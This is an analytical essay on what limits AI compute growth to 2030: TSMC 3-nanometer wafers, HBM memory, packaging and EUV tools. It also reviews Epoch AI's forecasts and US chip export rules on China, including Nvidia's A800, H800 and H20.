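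Epoch AI's figure of 11% was correct, and it meant that AI companies could still take plenty of wafers from other industries. It could have misled a forecaster in 2025, though, because it covered several generations of chipmaking, and nearly all the next accelerators were going to use just one of them. Anyone who had listed the planned chips by process could have foreseen that they would compete for the same wafers, although not how fast demand would grow.

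TSMC is adding 3-nanometer factories, which it does not normally do once a process has reached its planned capacity. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, two factories in Tainan, Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work and moving some steps to other factories.

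These measures have produced more than the March article might suggest. Wafers made on the 3-nanometer process brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while its total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. Revenue from 3-nanometer wafers therefore grew by about 60% in nine months. Higher prices may explain some of that growth, but Patel says TSMC has not raised prices the way memory makers have, so most of it is probably from extra output.

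AI companies can also take wafers from phones. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers set aside for smartphones in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, or about two gigawatts by Patel's figures. But TSMC offers little to buyers who want more than it has planned. When Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, Patel says, TSMC offered 5 to 10% extra for 2026. Nvidia had ordered earlier and had agreed not to cancel. Patel inferred this account from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong.

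SemiAnalysis sells its models of chip factories, accelerators and memory to this industry. A shortage makes those models more valuable, so outside evidence matters. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, supported the main claim in January 2026. Asked whether electricity was holding AI back, he said that large cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

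### Memory

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio could reach nearly four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026 but, at three times the area per bit, takes more than a fifth of the wafers.

The ratio also limits how much AI companies gain when people buy fewer phones and PCs. The article calculates that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would yield only a third as many bits of HBM, or about a quarter of that demand. SemiAnalysis' main forecast was a fall of 10 to 15%, which would free enough wafers to meet 11 to 16% of HBM demand. In the same month Patel suggested that phone sales might drop from 1.1 billion to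 800 million, a much steeper fall than his firm forecast.

Accelerators could in principle use ordinary DRAM, which provides more memory per wafer, but it would supply data too slowly to use most of the processor's arithmetic capacity. A stack of HBM4 moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, and Patel estimates that ordinary memory taking up the same length of the chip's edge would move at most 0.13 terabytes a second.

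Memory makers were slow to expand because they had lost money in 2023. They built almost no new factories for three or four years, and Patel does not expect important new ones before late 2027 or 2028. The shortage then raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that it became at least as profitable as HBM, which gave the makers less reason to switch wafers to HBM. By March, Micron was also behind the two Korean companies in reaching the speeds Nvidia wanted for HBM4.

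Prices give clear evidence that memory is scarce. SK Hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). TSMC's margin was 58.7%, but this does not show that wafers are less scarce than memory, because TSMC chooses to charge less than it could and describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic".

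In October, SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese report on the call, adds that 14 customers have signed supply agreements, typically for five years and with deposits, which cover just over half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. In saying it is sold out, SK Hynix also counts deals still under negotiation, and customers in a shortage often ask for more than they need, as data center developers do with grid connections. The signed agreements are therefore much better evidence of demand than the amount customers say they want.

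SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, partly because each new generation of memory is harder to make. It will finish the shells of its next factories early, then open their cleanrooms in stages and bring in tools as demand appears, according to a Korean report by 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. This shortens the lead time without committing the company to the full cost, and leaves it free to expand slowly.

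Some customers are already getting around the limit by asking for stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. The same number of DRAM chips then makes 50% more stacks, so the customers can build more accelerators, each with less memory. Chinese media reported that Nvidia was one of them and had also lowered its speed target for HBM4. SK Hynix called the change a sign of how far demand exceeded supply, and the workaround is good evidence that HBM supply is limiting accelerator production.

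Epoch AI's cost figures fit this account. The four big designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Memory's share of the total rose from about half in early 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025. This rise does not prove scarcity, because memory's share would have grown even at steady prices. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

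Patel says that about 30% of the $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, or $180 billion, will go to memory. Epoch AI's numbers imply about $30 billion of HBM in 2025. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI counts only the memory on the accelerators themselves, and because prices have risen steeply since then. Patel's figure also includes some of Nvidia's profit margin on the memory it resells, so it overstates what memory makers receive.

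### Whether packaging has eased

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described packaging as "tight but easing". In July, Wei called it "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still listed it as short, along with TSMC's two most advanced processes.

Part of the explanation, according to the March article, is that TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match the wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would have nothing to package. As a result, there is no surplus of either to show which one is limiting the other.

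Wei gave a better clue in July, when he welcomed rival packaging suppliers and suggested that tight packaging had somewhat held back his customers' growth (Liu 2026, *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases*). More packaging would help only customers who had spare wafers, as at least some of them evidently did. Wafers may well have been the limit for AI chips as a whole, but "easing" was too optimistic for companies that had not reserved packaging early.

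*TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that by June, Wei was naming several bottlenecks, including power, chip capacity, equipment and the companies that supply chipmakers. TSMC now sends staff to check how American data centers are progressing and whether they have power, and in October it reported favorable findings. Wei said that month that the gap between demand and supply was still large. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

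AI chip output kept growing quickly despite the shortages, though sales might have grown faster without them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. Over that time, analysts first named packaging as the bottleneck, then memory and power, and then wafers. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, during the wafer shortage, to the equivalent of two million H100s. About 65 percentage points of that increase came from extra chips and the rest from more powerful ones.

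### Patel's estimate for 2030

Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit on AI chip supply by 2028 or 2029, after the new cleanrooms open.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 55,000 logic wafers per gigawatt × 20 EUV passes | 1.1 million passes |
| Passes for 5-nanometer logic and DRAM | about 0.9 million |
| **Total per gigawatt** | **about 2 million** |
| One tool: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | about 590,000 passes a year |
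| Tools needed per gigawatt | about 3.5 |
| Tools in use by the end of 2030 | about 700 |
| **AI chips those tools could make** | **200 gigawatts a year** |

The 700 tools are the 250 to 300 that chipmakers already own, plus 70 that ASML will deliver in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little more each year until deliveries reach about 100 a year. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would take about a quarter of the 700 tools, and Patel considers it feasible.

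Patel has good reasons to think that ASML cannot speed up production much. Each tool has about 18 extremely precise mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes most of them, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. The light source comes from California and another main part from Connecticut. ASML has said its supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. It assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

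Buyers would gladly pay double for EUV tools, as they do for electricity, because the 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center costs about $50 billion. In the power shortage, higher prices brought in other makers of generators, but only ASML makes EUV tools. ASML has also kept its prices low, so its suppliers see little sign of how scarce the tools might become. Patel suggests that an investor could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten tools later, but he doubts that it would agree.

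### How firm the 200 gigawatts is

The estimate leaves out several things that could change by 2030, including improvements in the tools, which Patel says he ignored for simplicity. This table shows the estimate with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 200 |
| Tools delivered during 2030 come too late to count | 170 |
| AI gets 60% of the tools | 120 |
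| Tools delivered from 2026 on are 50% faster | 260 |
| ASML delivers 120, 140 and 160 tools in 2028, 2029 and 2030 | 240 |
| DRAM needs half as many EUV passes | 250 |

The least realistic assumption is that every EUV tool goes to AI, because phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers need EUV too. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would take 11 million 3-nanometer wafers a year. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that TSMC will make at least 1.1 million in 2026. Output of 3-nanometer or more advanced wafers would therefore have to grow about tenfold in four years while the number of tools grew about 2.5-fold, and other industries would have to give up nearly all of their share of the tools.

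Faster tools are a more likely change. Patel says the price of an EUV tool has risen from $150 million to about $400 million for 2028, while its capabilities, including the number of wafers it handles, have more than doubled. ASML and its suppliers are also working to double the power of the light source. Memory makers plan to stack DRAM cells in three dimensions around the end of the decade, which would yield many more bits per EUV pass. That would probably come too late to matter much in 2030, as would High-NA, ASML's next type of EUV tool, which TSMC plans to adopt that year.

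A large increase in ASML's output would have only a limited effect by 2030. The 2028 to 2030 deliveries in the table are about 50% higher than Patel expects, but the total rises by only a fifth, because most of the tools in use in 2030 will be ones that ASML delivered earlier or has already planned.

Chipmakers could also go back to older processes. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that TSMC has about as much 7-nanometer capacity as 3-nanometer, and that chips can be made at 7 nanometers without EUV, as Chinese companies do. Dylan Patel replied that newer chips gain far more than their FLOP/s suggest, because they move data faster. At 100 tokens a second, he says, Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times as fast as the H100 generation. But by his account both generations use the same process, so the gain came from design and networking, and designers could bring some of it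 to a new 7-nanometer chip. He accepts that companies might do this if computing became valuable enough.

The main risk with the estimate is treating a real limit as fixed. Patel is less likely to make that mistake than people who quote his number as a ceiling, since he gave it partly to show that Altman's plan was possible. He may also be wrong about the date. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add 84 gigawatts in 2030. If the country keeps about 70% of the world's AI data centers, that implies roughly 120 gigawatts worldwide, which would need 60% of the 700 EUV tools. By these forecasts, EUV becomes the limit in 2030 only if AI gets less than 60% of the tools or demand is higher than SemiAnalysis expects.

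TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described equipment supply as tight. If Patel is right, finished cleanrooms will eventually stand partly empty while their owners wait for EUV tools. That had not happened by October, when TSMC was installing tools in its second Arizona factory and expected to start production there slightly ahead of schedule.

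## Projections of AI compute to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large an AI training run companies could carry out by 2030. It expected electricity to limit them first, followed by chip supply. By the end of 2025, American AI data centers had more than twice the capacity that Epoch's figures implied for that date, and in 2026 chips looked scarcer than power.

### Four limits on a training run

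The largest training runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the record had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 probably needed. To find out whether that was possible, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow on its own.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
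|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power spread over many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays each time chips exchange results | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible.

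The range for data is the widest because small differences in the amount of text have large effects. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so with the usual 20 tokens per weight

FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens. Companies could also make up for scarce data by having models write training text, which Epoch AI guessed would roughly double the compute a run needs. Epoch AI left this out of its estimate because the evidence was thin.

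### The power calculation

Epoch AI scaled up the power use of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. Epoch then estimated how much power a single American company could obtain by 2030.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| **Power needed** | |
| Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s at 1,700 watts each | 27 megawatts |
| The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger | 135 gigawatts |
| Chips do four times as much work per watt | 34 gigawatts |
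| Chips use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, which halves the power | 17 gigawatts |
| The run lasts three times as long | **about 6 gigawatts** |
| **Power available** | |
| US data centers grow 15% a year from 40 gigawatts | 90 gigawatts |
| Uses other than AI grow 8% a year from 37 gigawatts to 60 | 30 gigawatts left for AI |
| The largest company has a third of that | 10 gigawatts |
| It puts 80% of its share into one run | **about 8 gigawatts** |

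The run is therefore 24 times more power-efficient than Llama's (4 × 2 × 3), but the factor of three comes from running longer, which spreads the same energy over more days. A 6-gigawatt run lasting 216 days would use about 30 terawatt-hours, nearly a sixth of what all American data centers used in 2024.

A single company was expected to have 8 gigawatts of power, slightly more than the 6 it needed. But in Epoch AI's middle estimate, it could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the efficiency assumed for 2030, those chips would draw about 40 gigawatts, five times the power available, so power was the binding limit.

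The 30 gigawatts for AI is the difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for all data centers. Growth of 10% a year would leave only about 12 gigawatts for AI in 2030, while 20% a year would leave about 60.

### Capacity at the end of 2025

Epoch AI counted 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, including all chips sold and the rest of the buildings that house them. It also traced chips through customs records and found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If power is split the same way, the US had about 22 gigawatts.

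That figure needs two corrections before it can be compared with the 2024 forecast. About a fifth of the chips sold were probably not yet running, and the figure includes cooling and electrical losses, which add about 20% to the power the computing equipment draws. Correcting for both leaves about 14 gigawatts. The forecast started from 3 gigawatts of computing equipment in North America at the end of 2023 and projected that AI capacity would grow 47% a year, which would have given 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

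The forecast gave the largest company a total of 10 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and that its internal forecast for 2027 was already in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

The ceiling was low mainly because Epoch AI took its growth rate from utilities' and analysts' forecasts of demand. A utility plans for the demand it expects, and it can build more if customers ask for more and pay for it. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, planned for data center demand to grow by 10 to 15% a year, although it had grown by 24% a year from 2017 to 2023. From plans like these, Epoch AI inferred that the region might have 10 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. CSIS later expected 20 gigawatts. Utilities across the country soon raised their forecasts too, partly because AI companies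 were asking for so much power.

Epoch AI based its projection of chip growth on recent expansions, including TSMC's plan to raise packaging capacity by 60% a year, which was already a response to the AI boom. So its forecast accounted for chip suppliers' response to new demand but assumed power suppliers would keep to their earlier plans. If Epoch AI had treated both the same way, it might not have found power to be the tighter limit.

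Epoch AI noted that power was probably easier to expand than chip production. It calculated that an AI company paying for all its own gas plants would add only about 20% to its hardware costs, or 40% by 2030 as chips became cheaper relative to the power they use. The US had also added a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI still used the published forecasts of power supply, which it called a conservative assumption, because new transmission lines take about ten years and it could not tell how quickly the other delays would ease.

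The chip forecast has held up better. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30 to 100% and each chip to get 44% faster, so computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold. But Epoch AI underestimated how quickly AI would use up advanced wafers. In its main forecast, AI used about 20% of them, and it mentioned AI chips dominating TSMC's best processes only as a possibility. In 2026, AI chips took more than half of the 3-nanometer output.

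### Lead times

The 2024 study examined what suppliers could deliver by 2030 but gave little attention to when buyers would have to order it. Another essay by Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the size of the investment.

| A company's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
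| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. They would rather expand in stages and see what each stage earns, which takes longer as lead times grow. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a company would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI thought the accumulated delays would push this back to about 2035.

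No such slowdown had appeared by late 2026. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. Lead times can also be much shorter than the table suggests. For example, xAI finished its first Memphis data center in 122 days.

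The AI companies could also grow faster than the chip industry by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, their share of the total doubles in about two and a half years and could pass 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Lead times may still limit growth, but a few years later than Epoch AI expected.

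### Money

The study largely did not address who would pay. By 2026, spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Bogaart and colleagues projected in June that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. That month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

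Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer gain share, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its AI spending every year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks that could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. The 2024 study gave a reason to think it might. The world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do much of their work would justify investing trillions of dollars. But investors would have to believe this early enough to order the factories.

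### Training, research and users

Any forecast of training runs also has to assume how companies divide their chips between training and serving users. The study estimated that about a quarter of the chips serve users if training compute quadruples each year and serving takes as much compute as the previous year's training did. It rounded the share for training up to 80% and assumed that a company could use all of it for one run.

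In practice, companies give training a smaller share of their compute than the 80% the forecast assumed. A later Epoch AI analysis found that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference. If a company gives a third of its compute to training, the 8 gigawatts available for one run drops to about 3.3. This error partly offsets the low estimate of total capacity, so the forecast for the largest run may turn out more accurate than the assumptions behind it.

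Inference is likely to need a bigger share of AI compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, and hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. A company short of chips has to weigh training a larger model against serving paying customers.

Training runs have been much smaller than the available hardware would allow. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. If each ran at 30% of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, together they would have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four days. Some models, possibly including Anthropic's strongest, may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither power nor chips could have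 kept a typical Claude model below that size.

According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, the very largest training runs paused because companies had run out of GPUs and needed time to build data centers, and because researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same compute. The limit on computing is therefore no longer a good guide to the size of the largest run, because a company can improve its models by using the same chips for experiments or better training methods.

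### The same figure calculated three ways

A calculation of the AI capacity that companies will add worldwide in 2030 shows that the choice of limit matters more than any other assumption. It starts from the capacity added in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year and that the total had tripled during it, so about 13 million were new. OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 gigawatts and 1.3 million H100-equivalents that year, which suggests about one gigawatt per million. At that rate, the world added roughly 13 gigawatts in 2025.

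If power is the limit, American AI capacity grows 47% a year to 30 gigawatts in 2030 under the 2024 study's method. That means adding about 10 gigawatts in 2030, or 13 worldwide if the US keeps a 72% share. The IEA's newer forecast is for 120 gigawatts of new data centers by the end of the decade, which would average at most about 24 gigawatts a year for AI.

**Limited by EUV tools.** Patel's estimate is 200 gigawatts a year, or 120 if other industries keep 40% of the tools.

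*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that annual additions of AI computing capacity are growing 2.5-fold a year. Five more years of that growth would multiply them by 98, to 1.3 billion H100-equivalents in 2030. If chips do 40% more work per watt each year, a gigawatt will run 5.4 million H100-equivalents by then, so that year's additions would need about 240 gigawatts.

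| Assumption | Gigawatts added in 2030 | Cost at $50 billion a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Power, by the 2024 method | 13 | $0.7 trillion |
| Power, from the IEA's forecast | 24 | $1.2 trillion |
| EUV tools, 60% for AI | 120 | $6 trillion |
| EUV tools, all for AI | 200 | $10 trillion |
| The 2.5-fold trend | 240 | $12 trillion |

The trend gives an estimate ten times the IEA's forecast and 18 times the 2024 method's. The 2024 method is already out of date because it implies that companies will add no more in 2030 than they did in 2025. The IEA's average may soon be too low as well, because Patel's figure of 20 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2026 implies nearly 30 worldwide if most of it is for AI.

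The growth trend in AI compute is a weak guide to 2030. Epoch AI notes that growth was about sixfold in 2023, then slowed to 2.5-fold a year, and may still be slowing. A forecaster who instead used the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found for the total stock since 2022 would get a 2030 figure four times as high. The 2.5-fold trend would also require more EUV tools than Patel expects to exist. If AI gets 60% of the tools, the trend first exceeds what they can supply in 2029, when it reaches about 135 gigawatts and the tools can support about 100.

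Money would probably run short before that. The trend implies spending of $12 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of current annual world output. If AI spending instead grew by 30% a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2030 and pay for about 57 gigawatts. That is well above the power-limited estimates but less than half the lower EUV estimate. It also depends on a guess about how much investors will spend, and each year they have been willing to spend much more than most forecasters expected.

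### Other projections

Other forecasts of the same period differ for the same reason. A report by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, put American AI capacity at about 5 gigawatts and expected more than 50 by 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*. Gartner, a market research firm, expects access to power, not silicon, to be the bottleneck by 2030 (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*). An online forecast, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, assumes that money will run short first.

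| Forecast | Limit assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and EPRI | None, since demand keeps growing | Over 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in the US by 2030 |
| Amir, on Gartner | Power | AI growth may stall by 2030 |
| IEA | Grids, equipment, packaging and memory | 120 gigawatts of new data centers worldwide by 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis | None fixed, since on-site generators fill the gap | 84 gigawatts added in the US in 2030 |
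| Patel | EUV tools | Up to 200 gigawatts added worldwide in 2030 |
| *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* | Money | 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028, 5-gigawatt ones by 2029 to 2031 |

The 50 gigawatts that Epoch AI and EPRI expected by 2030 now looks cautious. Reaching it from the 14 to 22 gigawatts that the US had at the end of 2025 would take growth of only 18 to 28% a year. Morales reports that 93 large AI sites alone have projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, although developers often cancel or shrink such projects.

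Epoch AI based its forecasts of how many large models companies will train by 2030 mainly on spending. It built a conservative and an aggressive scenario from the amount companies invest in the largest training run and the number of models they train. This approach avoids guessing which physical input will run out, but it still requires guessing how much investors will pay.

The forecast that assumes money will run short can be checked soon. It estimates that a 5-gigawatt training system would cost at least $50 billion a year, or $100 billion for the whole company if half its computing serves users. Spending would reach that level between 2029 and 2031, after which training compute would grow little faster than chips get cheaper. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass $100 billion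 in 2027, at least two years earlier than forecast.

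## US chip export rules and what limits China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. The rules rely on numbers officials can check, such as a chip's arithmetic speed, so officials must judge which physical limit matters most. The first rule considered arithmetic speed together with the speed of the links between chips, the second considered arithmetic speed alone, and limits on memory came later. Nvidia adapted its chips to each of the first two rules. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the main limit on China's own chip production, and the country's plentiful electricity has not made up for it.

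### The 2022 rule and slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022, to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Most license applications faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse them unless they saw a strong reason not to.

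Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that a chip needed a license only if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Kendler gave no reason for the figure of 600. It matched the link speed of Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip on sale in China at the time, and Kendler said the rule should cover only the most advanced chips in existence. Testing link speed also made sense if the worry was training, because large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The test also avoided restricting ordinary products such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale the same month. It could do about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second but had no fast links to other chips.

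Nvidia responded to the rule in about a month by offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with the H100, whose links run at 900, to make the H800. Both kept the full 16-bit arithmetic speed of the originals. The H800 lost most of its 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Nvidia could make these changes by disabling parts of chips it already produced, so it could respond far faster than BIS, which took a year to revise the rule.

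The slower links delay Chinese companies' work, but not by much. Data takes 2.25 times as long to cross an H800's links as an H100's. If an H100 spends 10% of its time waiting for those links, the same work takes 12.5% longer on an H800. If it spends 30%, the work takes 37.5% longer. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by having the chip compute while it sends data.

In December 2024, DeepSeek published details of how it had worked around the H800's slower links between chips. It had trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15%, to manage communication, so that data could move while the other units did arithmetic. They also limited the number of servers to which the chips sent each token's data, and did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. The export rule accounts for only some of the reserved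 units, since the network between servers was even slower than the links between chips and would have needed managing on H100s too.

BIS had targeted a real limit on training, but engineers could get around it with a modest loss of computing power. The H800 would have been a much weaker substitute if the rule had also capped its arithmetic speed.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap from November 17, 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and measured a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

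TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The H100 does 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, which is the old arithmetic threshold in new units (300 × 16).

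A limit on TPP alone would have encouraged companies to buy a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into quarters, each would have a TPP of 3,958 and fall below the limit. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters. Each quarter would still have the H100's density of 19.4, and a chip with a density of at least 5.92 needed a license if its TPP was at least 1,600. A second, looser category covered somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2.

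| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

The A800 and H800 both failed the new tests, so Nvidia replaced them with the H20. Its TPP of 148 × 16 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is also below the threshold for that test. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But BIS no longer limited link speed and had never set limits on memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 full-speed links and more memory bandwidth than the H100.

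Those choices suit inference, since memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate text. With the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples, an H100 can generate at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, and an H20 can generate 57. With many users, memory capacity matters too. The H100 has room for about 35 conversations and generates about 1,700 tokens a second in total. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 90 conversations, and reaches 2,100 tokens a second before arithmetic speed becomes the limit. An H100 is still nearly seven times as fast at processing prompts and far better for training.

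BIS had, in effect, treated arithmetic speed as the limit, which was roughly right for training. Inference mattered less in 2023 than it does now, but the memory wall had long been well known, and the H20's public specifications included its memory bandwidth.

One practical argument for simple thresholds is that an exporter can work out TPP from a chip's published specifications, whereas the speed at which the chip runs an AI model depends on the model, the software and the number of users. Kendler stressed that BIS had based the controls on technical parameters and not on any definition of AI. Even with two numbers to check, exporters sent in more than 100 questions within a week. BIS had also kept the scope narrow so that the rule would have "the least possible impact on commercial activity". Lost sales cost American companies money, and Nvidia later wrote off $4.5 billion when the government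 stopped it from selling the H20.

That is a good defense of using few numbers and fixed thresholds, but not of leaving out memory bandwidth, which is as easy to check as arithmetic speed. BIS later added bandwidth to a rule without making the rule much harder to apply.

### Memory controls and licenses

The export rules first covered memory in December 2024, but only as a component sold separately from a processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required a license to send China any stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. An HBM3 stack moves about 7, and every type then in production exceeded the threshold. BIS now treated memory as the limit on the chips that China makes itself. HBM already packaged with a processor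 fell under the separate rules for processors, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM.

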